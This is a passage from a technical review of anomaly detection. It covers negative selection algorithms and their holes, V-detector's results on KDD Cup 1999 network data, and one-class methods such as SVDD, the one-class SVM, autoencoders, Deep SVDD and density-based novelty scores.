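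Stibor went further and called "hole" an improper term. If the normal set is only a sample, a useful system has to accept some strings outside it. Once every possible detector is in place, the holes are the only strings outside the sample that the system accepts.

### Leaving out one normal string at a time

We can test this with Stibor's example by removing one of the six normal strings, deriving the chunk detectors again from the other five, and presenting the removed string as a new input. The result depends on whether each window of the removed string also appears in at least one of the other five.

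| String left out | Windows that no other string supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 01011 | 3 | Flagged |
| 01100 | 0 | Accepted |
| 01110 | 2 | Flagged |
| 10010 | 3 | Flagged |
| 10100 | 2 | Flagged |
| 11100 | 1 | Flagged |

Removing 01100 from the normal set leaves the ten detectors unchanged, because 01110 also begins with 011 and 11100 has the same second and third windows. The string therefore becomes a fourth hole. Removing 01011 instead frees all three of its windows for use as detectors, so three detectors now match it.

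The same kind of removal justifies the Good-Turing estimate, which is 100% here because each of the six strings occurs only once. The system would flag five of the six, or 83%, and the difference is due entirely to a hole. Six strings are far too few to estimate a real false alarm rate, but the test works on a normal set of any size and requires only a count of how many strings supply each window. Like the Good-Turing estimate, it can't reveal a condition that is missing from the whole set.

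The middle column is also Textor's novelty score for each left-out string. An operator who raised the alarm only for scores of 2 or more would accept 11100 as well as 01100. But with all six strings stored, the same threshold would flag 12 strings instead of 23. False alarms were also a problem outside toy examples. *Foundations of r-contiguous Matching in Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection* (Stibor, 2009) lists a high false alarm rate among the difficulties people had noticed with this kind of matching.

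### The hole peak

As the normal set grows, it supplies more windows, and the number of ways to combine them grows faster still. Stibor followed this process for random strings of 15 bits with r = 11, from an empty normal set up to all 32,768 possible strings. His formulas give these approximate numbers:

| Normal strings | Holes | Strings the system can flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 28,300 |
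| 3,000 | 11,200 | 18,600 |
| 8,500 | 22,000 | 2,300 |
| 20,000 | 12,800 | Almost none |

Stibor calls the maximum number of holes the hole peak. At that point hardly any valid detectors remain, and about two-thirds of all possible strings are holes. After the peak, the number of holes falls only because strings that were holes are added to the normal set. A builder who keeps adding normal data would see false alarms disappear and might take that as success, even though the system had almost stopped detecting anything.

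Random strings are a harder test than real data, which are more repetitive and so contain fewer distinct windows, leaving more free for detectors. Still, a small reduction in r can sharply increase the number of holes, the strings that no valid detector can match. With 250 random strings of 32 bits and r = 9, D'haeseleer and colleagues counted about 2.2 million holes under the r-contiguous rule, or 0.05% of all possible strings. With r = 8 there were 518 million, or 12%, so no collection of detectors could have reached a miss rate of 10%.

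Raising r towards the full string length moves the peak to larger normal sets and reduces the number of holes. If r equals the string length, there are no holes, and the system flags every string it hasn't seen. r therefore determines how much the system generalises, and the builder needs some idea of how unseen normal inputs resemble the stored ones to choose it well.

The holes also need to fall inside the normal region. To check this, Stibor generated 1,000 points in a compact region of a square and wrote each as 16 bits, eight for each coordinate. With r below 8, the few holes that appeared lay outside the normal region. With r from 8 to 11, they fell inside it, and r = 10 worked best. Above 11, the detectors covered the gaps between the stored points, so unseen normal points would have set off alarms. His explanation for the misplaced holes is that a window shorter than eight bits cannot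 hold a whole coordinate, so it loses information about where a point lies.

That is a problem for records made of several fields. If one field takes 8 bits and another takes 14, a 12-bit window is too long for the first and too short for the second. The 49-bit network records have this problem because they join an 8-bit local address to a 32-bit remote one.

### Permutation masks

Holes depend on which bits are neighbours, so reordering the bits changes the holes. Hofmeyr proposed using such reorderings, called permutation masks, to reduce the number of undetectable strings. D'haeseleer and colleagues suggested using a different permutation on each computer, in the hope that one computer would detect strings that another missed.

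Stibor and colleagues give a four-bit example. With r = 3, the normal strings 0001 and 1000 create two holes, 0000 and 1001. A mask then moves the first bit of every string to second place, the second to fourth, the fourth to third and the third to first. The normal strings become 0010 and 0100, which create no holes, so the system can detect both of the strings it missed before. The same mask introduces holes if the normal strings are originally 0100 and 0010, because it turns them into 0001 and 1000.

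Using several masks reduces the blind spots, but it also reduces generalisation, because removing a hole removes whatever useful tolerance it provided. In the six-string example, 01100 was the only string that the system still accepted after it was left out of the normal set. Suppose a second computer swaps the first and last bits of every string. This leaves 01100 unchanged, but none of the other five strings now ends in 100, so the second computer flags 01100. If an alarm on either computer counts, the pair would flag each of the six strings when it is left out.

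Random masks can also put holes far from the normal data. Stibor and colleagues tried them on 16-bit points from two normal regions, one round and the other banana-shaped. Without a mask, and with r between 8 and 10, the holes fell in or near the normal region. They then applied 50 random masks to each data set, which mixed the bits of the two coordinates and scattered the holes across the whole square, in some cases in much larger numbers than before. A system with such a mask would accept points far from anything normal and flag unseen points in the middle of the normal region.

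A carefully chosen mask might avoid this, but 16 bits can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders, and Stibor and colleagues suspect that finding a good order is computationally infeasible. When the data start out as measurements, as these points do, a builder can avoid needing a mask by keeping the numbers as they are and using spheres as detectors instead of bit strings.

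## Negative selection on numerical data and how it compares with simpler methods

Sensor readings and traffic statistics are numbers, and converting them to strings can make negative selection unworkable. Kim and Bentley tried the conversion on network traffic in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001). They described each connection by 33 fields, such as its duration and number of packets, and replaced each numerical value with one of ten numbered ranges. Their normal set was 154 connections to outside mail servers.

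Kim and Bentley used the r-contiguous rule. With r = 4, their program failed to find a single valid detector in a day. With r = 9, each detector took about 70 seconds, and they stopped at 1,000 detectors after about 20 hours. Those detectors caught only 14% to 16% of the connections recorded during four simulated intrusions, and they flagged 12.6% of the normal connections held back for testing. Kim and Bentley calculated that they would need about 644 million detectors to catch 80%, and that generating them on the same computer would take 1,429 years. They concluded that negative selection should be used only to filter out bad detectors produced by another method.

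The faster string algorithms that Elberfeld and Textor later designed would remove the wait but wouldn't reduce the false alarms. At the same r, a complete set of detectors flags everything the 1,000 detectors flagged, and probably much more.

### Spheres of varying size

Real-valued negative selection keeps measurements as numbers and rescales each field to run from 0 to 1, so a record with n fields becomes a point in an n-dimensional cube. Every normal point gets a tolerance radius, and any input within that radius counts as normal. The detectors are spheres that avoid these tolerance zones, and the system flags any input that falls inside one of the spheres.

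González and colleagues gave all their spheres the same radius, which is awkward because small spheres take a long time to fill open space and large ones don't fit into narrow gaps. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the Last Decade*, describe V-detector, by Ji and Dasgupta, as the most influential later version. It lets the radius vary and works as follows:

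1. Pick a random point in the cube.
2. If an existing sphere contains the point, add one to a counter and pick another point.
3. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero, measure the distance to the nearest normal point and subtract the tolerance radius. The result is the radius of a new sphere centred on the random point. Keep the sphere if its radius is larger than the tolerance radius.
4. Stop when the counter reaches 1/(1 − c₀), where c₀ is the coverage the builder wants, or when the number of spheres reaches a set maximum.

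In the earlier pump example, normal readings lie between 2 and 4 on both axes, and we keep the scale at 0 to 10 for simplicity. Suppose the tolerance radius is 0.5, the program picks (8, 7), and the nearest normal reading is (4, 4), at a distance of 5. The new detector then has a radius of 4.5 and covers as much area as 81 discs of radius 0.5. It also contains (7, 3), the heavy-load reading missing from the normal set, so that reading still causes a false alarm.

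The tolerance radius controls how far the system generalises, much as r does for strings, but it is hard to choose. Stibor, Mohr and Timmis (2005) found in *Is negative selection appropriate for anomaly detection?* that real-valued negative selection needed examples of anomalies as well as normal data to reach high accuracy, while a one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around the normal data, needed only normal examples. In his 2006 thesis, Stibor describes choosing the radius by trying many values and keeping the one with the best balance of detection and false alarms. This requires labelled anomalies, which someone trying to detect unfamiliar failures doesn't have.

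### Why measured coverage misleads

For a target coverage of 80%, V-detector stops after five random points in a row land inside existing spheres. Five points are too few to reliably show that the target has been reached. If the spheres cover only 60% of the cube, the chance that five points in a row all land inside is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the program may have several chances to stop this way before coverage rises much. Stibor ran the algorithm twice with this target on the same nine points in a square. It stopped after 26 spheres in one run and 11 in the other.

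A target of 99% requires 100 points in a row, and in two dimensions that works much better. In many dimensions, it can fail badly. The volume of an n-dimensional sphere of radius r is

V = πⁿᐟ² rⁿ / Γ(n/2 + 1),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. In 41 dimensions, a sphere of radius 1 has a volume of about 1.4 billionths, while a sphere of radius 3 has a volume of 5.11 × 10¹⁰. The whole cube has a volume of 1. A modest change in radius therefore takes a detector from covering almost nothing to having 51 billion times the volume of the space it is supposed to help fill.

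Stibor thought that a few such spheres would leave much of the cube uncovered, and that the stopping rule failed because it estimated their volume imprecisely. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Two random points in a 41-dimensional cube lie about 2.6 apart, so a sphere of radius 3 around a random point contains about 95% of the cube on average, and one of radius 3.3 contains about 99.8%. A hundred random points in a row can easily fall inside a single sphere of radius 3.3, and the estimate is then roughly right as a share of volume.

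But real records are not spread evenly through the cube. In the network data that Stibor used, many fields are at or near 0 or 1, so the records lie close to corners. Any given corner is about 3.7 from a random point, outside both those spheres, and random test points almost never land near a corner. High measured coverage is therefore no evidence that the spheres cover the places where attacks occur. Stibor was right that the spheres miss many of the corners, though the corners hold little of the volume.

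### The comparison on network data

Stibor tested V-detector on data from KDD Cup 1999, a contest in detecting network attacks. Each record uses 41 fields to describe one connection. He drew 20 random subsets, each with 9,727 normal records and 39,256 attacks. He trained each method on a subset's normal records and then used it to classify the whole subset. Because V-detector places its spheres at random, he ran it 20 times on each subset.

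| Method | Attacks caught | Normal records flagged | Spheres or records stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-detector, best setting | 2.7% | 0% | 1.4 |
| One-class support vector machine | 99.8% | 1.0% | 103 |
| Every normal record stored with a tolerance zone | 100% | 0% | 9,727 |

Stibor tried tolerance radii from 0.000005 to 0.1 to find one that suited V-detector, but its detection rate never exceeded 2.7%. The algorithm had a target coverage of 99% and a limit of 1,000 spheres, but it stopped after creating one or two. A Parzen window, which estimates the density of normal data by placing a small bump on every stored record, detected 99.9% of the attacks.

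The false alarm rates are close to meaningless because the normal test records were the same ones the methods had trained on. A program that stores every normal record can't raise a false alarm on any of them, because each matches its own copy. V-detector can't either, because its spheres avoid every training record. With a tolerance radius of 0.000005, the program that stored every record would have rejected almost any new connection that wasn't a near-exact copy of an old one, yet it would still have raised no false alarms on this test.

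The attacks were also poorly balanced. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a computer or its network connection, made up 98.9% of them. A typical subset contained about 11 attempts to gain access from a remote machine and an average of 0.5 attempts by an ordinary user to seize administrator rights. A detector could miss every attack of these two kinds and still catch 99.97% of the total. The records were already seven years old when Stibor finished his thesis, and they are a poor guide to current traffic.

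These faults weaken the evidence for the methods that did best more than they explain V-detector's poor result. Reusing the training records could not have lowered V-detector's detection rate, and missing 97% of the attacks is worse if they were easy to find.

V-detector did much better on the four-dimensional data that Stibor also used, Fisher's iris data, which has four measurements on each of 150 flowers from three species. With all 50 versicolor flowers as the normal set, V-detector flagged 86% of the other two species, according to figures from Ji and Dasgupta. Storing every versicolor flower with the same tolerance radius flagged 98%. The results of the one-class support vector machine depended heavily on its kernel, the formula that measures how similar two records are. With the Gaussian kernel, which Stibor also used on the network data, it flagged 89% to 92% of the other two species,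 but also 3% to 12% of the versicolor flowers. With the other kernels he tried, it flagged an average of at most 70% of the other species over repeated runs. Stibor acknowledged that both sphere-based methods did better overall than the statistical ones on his small data sets.

### Whether to model the complement at all

Stibor objected to negative selection on principle as well as for its results. He argued that if describing normal data and describing everything else lead to the same decisions, the builder should choose the simpler description. In many dimensions, normal data is simpler to describe because the space outside the normal region is vastly larger than the region itself.

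Each of V-detector's spheres stops at the edge of the nearest tolerance zone, the region around a normal point that counts as normal. If the spheres filled all the available space, the inputs they did not cover would be almost exactly those inside the tolerance zones. A program that stores the normal points has those zones from the start, whereas V-detector can only approximate them, leaving gaps between its spheres where attacks can go undetected.

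Gaps in coverage can also help, since an unseen normal input that falls into one causes no false alarm. V-detector raised fewer false alarms than comparing inputs with stored examples did when Stibor withheld some of the normal records in a medical data set. But a random search determines where the gaps are, so they are a poor way to decide which inputs to tolerate.

A program that stores every record may have to measure a connection's distance to all 9,727 of them to classify it. Stibor considered this much comparison infeasible for very large data sets. The support vector machine kept only about a hundred of the records. Stibor recommended methods of that kind and concluded that further work on negative selection for anomaly detection was "not meaningful".

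In *Search and Learning in the Immune System*, Textor (2011) replied that such a broad claim had no firm theoretical basis, though his reply concerned only string detectors. He and Elberfeld had already disproved the claim that string detectors inevitably take too much time and memory. He agreed with Stibor that relying on r alone to generalise probably works poorly, but pointed out that counting how many detectors match an input is another way to generalise, which nobody had tried in applied work. He also agreed that statistical methods should cope better with errors in the data. But many of them need strings converted to numbers first, which can lose information, while negative selection can use the strings directly.

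A year later, Textor (2012) tested this in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, using the efficient algorithms on 14 real-world data sets. He compared r-chunk and r-contiguous detectors with methods based on kernels (measures of similarity between strings), finite automata and the frequencies of short substrings. Negative selection performed slightly better on average than any of the other methods. He concluded that the widespread view of it as uncompetitive "may be inaccurate".

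This study is the best evidence in favour of negative selection, and a fair reason not to dismiss the string version on performance. But the string version was only slightly ahead on average, so it may not have done better on most of the data sets. The study also provides no evidence for V-detector, which uses spheres.

Textor's result also doesn't refute Stibor's objection in principle, at least for chunks. A program can store only the normal windows and count how many of an input's windows are not among them, which gives the same score as counting the matching chunk detectors. So the result supports comparing inputs piece by piece, which a builder can do without generating detectors for the complement.

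A better argument for storing the complement comes from systems spread over many computers. Suppose four computers each hold a quarter of the normal patterns. When one of them receives an input it doesn't recognise, it has to query the other three before raising an alarm, because any of them might hold the matching pattern. If each computer holds a quarter of the detectors instead, a match on any one computer is enough to raise the alarm. Kim and Bentley, despite their own results, credited earlier work by D'haeseleer with showing several advantages of this kind of distributed detection. The advantage matters when communication is slow or unreliable, but less so when every computer can store a full copy of a compact model, such as a hundred support vectors.

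Privacy is another possible reason to use negative selection. Gupta and Dasgupta describe how negative selection led to negative databases, which store the complement of a set of records, and report that the idea has influenced research on authentication and data security. A thief who copies such a database doesn't get a plain list of the records, but may be able to work them out from the complement. In the six-string example from the previous section, anyone who has all ten chunk detectors can recover every window in the normal set by listing the windows the detectors don't match. Keeping the records secret therefore requires a representation that is hard to reverse, which ordinary negative selection does not provide.

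Gupta and Dasgupta also defend the method's accuracy, stating that it can handle high-dimensional data on which one-class support vector machines fail when the data are nonlinear. Stibor's network results suggest otherwise, and his support vector machine used a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries. Dasgupta co-invented V-detector, so the claim needs independent tests before readers rely on it.

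### Recent papers

Stibor complained in 2006 that researchers kept comparing versions of negative selection with each other and never with established methods. Researchers have continued to produce new versions, and Gupta and Dasgupta list 25 notable ones from 2012 to 2020. Many of these change how the program places its detectors or sets their size.

One of these, EvoSeedRNSA, uses a genetic algorithm to choose the random seeds that generate its detectors. Gamberi and Bianchini (2026), in *Quantum Genetic Optimization for Negative Selection Algorithms in Anomaly Detection*, replaced that genetic algorithm with a quantum one, which they simulated on an ordinary computer. They tested it on a single data set of 78,600 financial transactions and compared it only with the classical EvoSeedRNSA, not with a support vector machine, density estimate or neural network. In their first test, the quantum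 version caught more of the high-risk transactions but raised more false alarms and had lower overall accuracy.

Their training method also differs from negative selection. It scores each candidate detector by the share of known high-risk transactions within a set distance of it, and it has no step that discards candidates for matching normal transactions. It therefore searches for fraud similar to the known cases. Even a large improvement over EvoSeedRNSA on this test would not show how well the method detects new kinds of fraud.

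*Earth Surface Immune System for Rapid Monitoring of Unknown Anomalies* (2026) uses the term even more loosely. The system looks for events such as disasters in images of the Earth. The first stage scores how anomalous each pixel is, without reference to any category. The "negative selection" stage then compares the highlighted patches with text prompts describing known types of anomaly to identify them. People wrote these prompts in advance, so the stage's performance doesn't show whether detectors generated from normal data work.

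## Fitting a boundary around normal data

One-class classifiers describe the normal data and leave the rest of the space alone. (From here on, "detector" again means the whole alarm system.) Most of them share one aim, which is to find a region that holds most normal inputs in as little volume as possible. Ruff and colleagues write it as

C_α = the smallest region C with P(C) ≥ 1 − α,

where P is the distribution of normal inputs and α is the share of them that the builder is willing to flag. If normal inputs have a density, the smallest region consists of the points where that density exceeds some cut-off, so this is the density rule from the first section in another form.

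The builder keeps the region around the normal data small to miss fewer anomalies. Without examples of anomalies, the builder has to assume where they are likely to fall. If they are equally likely to fall anywhere in a bounded space, the share of anomalies that the detector misses equals the share of the space that the region fills. Ruff and colleagues note that several well-known methods assume this even spread without stating it. This assumption fits some faults poorly, since a bearing that is just starting to wear gives readings close to normal ones.

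Suppose a machine has a slow setting and a fast one, and the normal readings from one of its sensors are 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. The shortest single interval that contains them runs from 1 to 10, so it accepts a new reading of 6, which neither setting produces. A rule that accepts only readings within 1.5 of a stored one rejects 6, because the nearest stored readings, 3 and 9, are both 3 away. The rule accepts readings from −0.5 to 4.5 and from 7.5 to 11.5. These ranges have a total length of 9, the same as the single interval, but they exclude the middle of the gap between 3 and 9.

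If someone had logged only the slow setting, the stored readings would not include 9 and 10. The interval would shrink to between 1 and 3 and reject a normal reading of 10. The neighbour rule would reject it too, since the nearest stored reading would be 7 away. The neighbour rule's extra flexibility fixed the mistake at 6, but it can't prevent this false alarm.

### Densities and neighbours

The Parzen window that Stibor tested on network data, with its bump on every stored record, is a kernel density estimate. Leaving out a constant, the estimate at x is

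f(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the width of the bumps. For the five readings and σ = 1, f is 0.32 at 10 and 0.005 at 6, so almost any sensible cut-off rejects 6. With σ = 5, f is 0.57 at 10, 0.68 at 1 and 0.75 at 6. The wide bumps fill the gap so thoroughly that 6 looks more normal than two of the stored readings.

The builder can choose the width from normal data alone by leaving out each reading in turn and estimating its density from the others. With the constant restored, the five left-out readings are jointly about 11 times more probable under σ = 1 than under σ = 5. This works well in one dimension, but Ruff and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This growth rules out the method for raw images.

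Fitting a single Gaussian needs far less data. Its novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean adjusted for how much each field varies and how the fields vary together. However, a Gaussian has the same basic shape whatever the data look like. For example, the mean of the five readings is 5, so a single Gaussian gives 6 a low novelty score.

Nearest-neighbour rules use distances to stored examples directly, without estimating a density. A single distance limit works poorly when normal data are dense in some places and sparse in others. Suppose the stored readings come every 0.1 between 0 and 1, and every 1 between 10 and 20. A limit of 1.5 suits the second group but accepts a reading of 2, whose distance from the first group is ten times that group's spacing. The local outlier factor deals with this by comparing the density around an input with the density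 around its neighbours. Isolation forest instead cuts the space at random places, on the expectation that a few cuts will separate an outlier from everything else.

### The two support-vector methods

Detection requires only the boundary, so estimating the whole density is more work than necessary. Two methods from around 2000 fit the boundary directly. Both implicitly map each input x to a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. They use only the inner products k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩, which the kernel k gives without computing φ(x). The kernel is usually Gaussian, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

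Support vector data description, which Tax and Duin (2004) present in *Support Vector Data Description*, encloses the mapped data in a sphere with centre c and radius R:

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ
subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Each ξᵢ measures how far a training point sticks out of the sphere, and the second term charges for it. The one-class support vector machine of Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, uses a flat boundary instead. It looks for a plane that separates the mapped data from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

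minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ
subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here w is the direction perpendicular to the plane, and ρ sets the plane's position.

The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for leaving training points outside the boundary. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort, 2015) restates its main property for the one-class SVM. At most a share ν of the training points lie strictly outside the boundary, and at least a share ν are support vectors, the points on or outside the boundary that determine its position. With enough independent data and a kernel such as the Gaussian, both shares approach ν. ν can therefore serve as a rough target for the false alarm rate, though with a small training sample the rate on new normal inputs may be quite different.

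With no kernel mapping, the sphere around the five sensor readings is an interval. For any ν below 0.4, the best interval runs from 1 to 10, with R² = 20.25. At ν = 0.5, each unit of ξ adds 0.4 to the objective, and the best interval shrinks to between 2 and 9. Its R² is 12.25, and the readings 1 and 10 each have ξ = 8, so the objective is 12.25 + 0.4 × 16 = 18.65. The detector now rejects two normal readings and still accepts 6. Adjusting ν changes the size of the interval, but excluding the gap requires a different shape of boundary, which a Gaussian kernel of width 1 provides.

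With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods give the same boundary. Since k(x, x) = 1, every mapped point lies at distance 1 from the origin, and

‖φ(x) − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2⟨c, φ(x)⟩.

Being close to c is then the same as having a large inner product with c, so the sphere cuts off the same cap of points as a plane perpendicular to c. In both optimisation problems, the solution is a weighted sum of mapped training points, with weights γᵢ that add up to 1 and never exceed 1/νn. The first method maximises Σγᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) − ΣΣγᵢγⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), and the second minimises ½ΣΣγᵢγⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). With a Gaussian kernel, Σγᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) always equals 1, so the same weights solve both problems.

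Both methods then accept x if Σγᵢk(x, xᵢ) is large enough. At ν = 1 all the weights equal 1/n and, as Thomas and colleagues point out, the sum becomes the kernel density estimate given earlier. At smaller ν most of the weights are zero, so the detector stores only the support vectors and runs faster. The sum then follows the density near the boundary but can be badly wrong elsewhere.

Without a Gaussian kernel, the position of the origin matters. *One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) describes Campbell and Bennett's objection that the origin is an assumption about where anomalies lie. For the sensor, a plane without a kernel is a lower limit. It accepts every reading above 1, including 1,000, because it only separates the data from zero.

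The Gaussian kernel's width, σ, must still be chosen. Thomas and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a mixture of Gaussians and tried to recover the smallest region holding 95% of the distribution. When they set ν to keep at least 95% of the sample inside, no width gave a good approximation. They got better results by choosing a larger ν, so that the kernel sum followed the density well beyond the boundary, and then moving the cut-off until 95% of held-out data fell inside. They preferred the σ that gave the smallest volumes, which they estimated by scattering random points over a box around the data. Almost none of those points land inside the region when the data have many dimensions, so Thomas and colleagues advise against volume-based measures above about ten.

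Khan and Madden report that Tax and Duin's method starts to reject normal points in sparse areas when the density of normal data varies a lot. The rejected points are often the rare but acceptable inputs that a builder most wants to keep.

### Reconstructing the input

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a narrow middle layer. An encoder reduces the input to a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the input from them. Training minimises the average squared difference between normal examples and their copies. The squared difference between a new input and its copy is then used as its novelty score. Ideally, the network learns only the regularities of normal data and so copies other inputs badly. The narrow layer is one way to make this possible, because an unrestricted network could copy every input perfectly without learning those regularities.

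The simplest autoencoder uses only linear functions and learns the same thing as principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. If two sensors measure the same pressure, for example, normal readings might lie along the line from (2, 2) to (4, 4), and the network can store a position on that line as one number. It copies (3, 3) exactly but turns (3, 5) into (4, 4), and the squared error of 1² + 1² = 2 shows that the sensors disagree. It also copies (9, 9) exactly, although no normal pressure comes near 9, because it has learned how the two readings relate but not the range of normal values.

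More complex autoencoders can fail in a similar way. In *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024) judge the results of autoencoders unsatisfactory because the networks generalise too well, and report that variants of the design have not helped much. Hayashi and colleagues had earlier trained a network to turn every normal image into one fixed "goal" image. It did better than autoencoders, and they attributed this to its weaker generalisation. But its results depended on the goal image, and there is no obvious way to choose a good one using only normal data.

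### Deep SVDD and the collapse

Kernel methods depend on a formula that somebody chose in advance, and distances between raw pixels say little about what a picture shows. Deep SVDD, which Ruff and others introduced in the late 2010s, trains a neural network φ to do the mapping. In its simpler form it minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W‖²,

where the second sum runs over the weight matrices W of the network and keeps the weights small. The novelty score of a new input is its squared distance from c after mapping.

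A network can minimize this objective by mapping every input to c, which makes the average distance zero. Such a network is useless for detection because it gives a dangerous input the same score as a normal one. An autoencoder is less prone to this collapse because its decoder can't reconstruct different inputs if the encoder always gives the same output.

*Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (Im, Oh and Park, 2026) lists the usual safeguards against a network mapping every input to the centre, c. The builder fixes c before training at a point other than zero, because a network could otherwise map everything to c by setting all its weights to zero. The layers have no bias terms, the constants a network normally adds to its weighted sums, because a network with zero weights could produce c from those constants alone. The builder also avoids activation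 functions with an upper limit, such as the sigmoid, because a unit held near its limit gives nearly the same output for every input and can act as a bias.

These precautions can still fail. If one pixel, perhaps in a timestamp border or at the edge of a lens hood, has the same non-zero value in every training picture, the network can use it as its constant. Ruff and colleagues list further remedies, including penalizing the network when the mapped points vary too little, adding a reconstruction task, and keeping the whole mapping φ fixed instead of training it. Partial collapse is harder to notice. Training teaches the network to ignore whatever varies among normal examples, so it may miss an anomaly that differs from them only in those respects.

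Im and colleagues still used Deep SVDD as a baseline in 2026, when they tested a version of it with a simulated quantum circuit. They set the radius to the distance from the centre to the farthest training point, so a single undetected fault in the training data can enlarge the accepted region.

### How the methods compare

Ruff and colleagues tested nine detectors on two collections. One contains handwritten digits with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur and added stripes. The other has photographs of fifteen kinds of manufactured product or material, some of them damaged. Averaging their AUROC figures over the fifteen cases in each collection gives the following for five of the methods:

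| Method | Corrupted digits | Damaged products |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Support vector data description | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Deep one-class classifier | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The autoencoder is the best of the five methods on digits and the worst on products, so a builder who tested on only one collection would choose the wrong method for the other. The methods differ even more on single cases. On brightened digits, the deep one-class classifier has an AUROC of 0.14, meaning it mostly scored them as more normal than untouched ones, while the autoencoder separated the two perfectly. On zippers, the autoencoder has an AUROC of 0.35 and the deep classifier 0.92.

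Detectors with equally perfect results can also respond to different features. Three of the detectors separated striped digits from clean ones without error, and Ruff and colleagues then traced which pixels had raised the anomaly scores. The density estimate responded to both the stripes and parts of the digit. The deep classifier relied heavily on vertical edges, so its perfect result on vertical stripes is weak evidence that it would detect damage of another shape.

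Hayashi and colleagues raise a more basic objection to published results. In a common test, researchers take one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 as normal, train on it alone, and treat the other nine as anomalies. Hayashi and colleagues found that none of the top nine methods on this test had learned from one class alone. Some used outlier exposure, in which the builder trains the detector to separate normal images from a large collection of other images. Others started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects and animals. Hayashi and colleagues want researchers to exclude both groups from comparisons of one-class methods, but accept the use of these methods in anomaly detection generally.

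This is partly a dispute about terminology, and someone who needs a working detector has no reason to refuse a pretrained network that helps, but pretraining does affect what the test scores mean. ImageNet contains many dogs, ships and trucks, so a network trained on it has already learned to tell apart most of the classes that the test treats as unfamiliar. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect a hazard that resembles nothing in ImageNet.

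### Why high likelihood does not mean normal

Densities are difficult to estimate in many dimensions, but some generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, can compute a density for any input. A normalising flow, for instance, is a reversible network that turns an input x into a point z from a simple distribution. It calculates the density of x as the density of z times a factor for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. The negative logarithm of that density can fail completely as a novelty score for images, even though it seems ideal for the purpose.

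A standard Gaussian with 100 dimensions, where each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, shows part of the reason. Its log density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. A sample's squared distance is the sum of 100 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so samples typically lie about 10 from the centre. The density at the centre is therefore about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times the density at a typical sample. Yet the chance that a sample falls within 5 of the centre is less than one in ten trillion.

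Volume accounts for the difference. The density at distance 5 is about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the density at distance 10, but a thin shell at distance 10 has 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 5, which more than offsets its lower density. Nearly all samples therefore fall in a shell around distance 10, which researchers call the typical set. A density threshold that accepts this shell also accepts the region it encloses, where the density is higher. Minimizing the accepted volume does little to exclude that region, because the ball of radius 5 takes up less than 10⁻³⁰ of the ball of radius 10, and cutting it out would barely reduce the volume.

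Suppose a second process has the same centre but half the spread in every coordinate. Its samples lie at a distance of about 5 from the centre, so nearly all of them get a higher density than any normal sample. The AUROC of the density score is then close to 0, far worse than chance.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found this pattern in real images. They trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images, and two other kinds of generative model did the same. Reversing the score would not fix this, because a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood. The house-number photographs are smoother and vary less around a similar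 average colour, much like the process with half the spread. Ruff and colleagues cite later work suggesting that low-level features dominate the likelihood in these models, partly because of the networks' design.

Nalisnick and others soon proposed a typicality test, which raises an alarm when the log density is unusually high or unusually low. It detects the process with half the spread but misses the point (10, 0, 0, …, 0). That point lies 10 from the centre, so it has the same density as a typical sample, even though its first coordinate is ten standard deviations from the mean. The test works best on batches of inputs from the same source, but a runtime monitor often has to test a single input.

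Two other fixes correct the likelihood for how simple an image is. Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second model on randomly altered copies of the normal data and subtracted its log likelihood, so that features common to any background would cancel. Serrà and colleagues (2020) used the size of the compressed image file as the correction, since smooth images compress well. Both fixes greatly improved detection on pairs like CIFAR-10 and house numbers. But they require the builder to decide in advance which image features do not matter, and that decision may be wrong for another kind of anomaly.

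*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) showed that a better model would not remove the difficulty, because density depends on how one records the data. If normal readings u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their density is 1 everywhere. If one records y = u² instead, the density becomes 1/(2u), which is 5 at u = 0.1 and 0.56 at u = 0.9. The reading at 0.9 now looks nine times less normal than the one at 0.1, though nothing about the machine has changed. A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because the change multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Since the argument assumes a perfect model, it also applies to the much stronger image generators of 2026.

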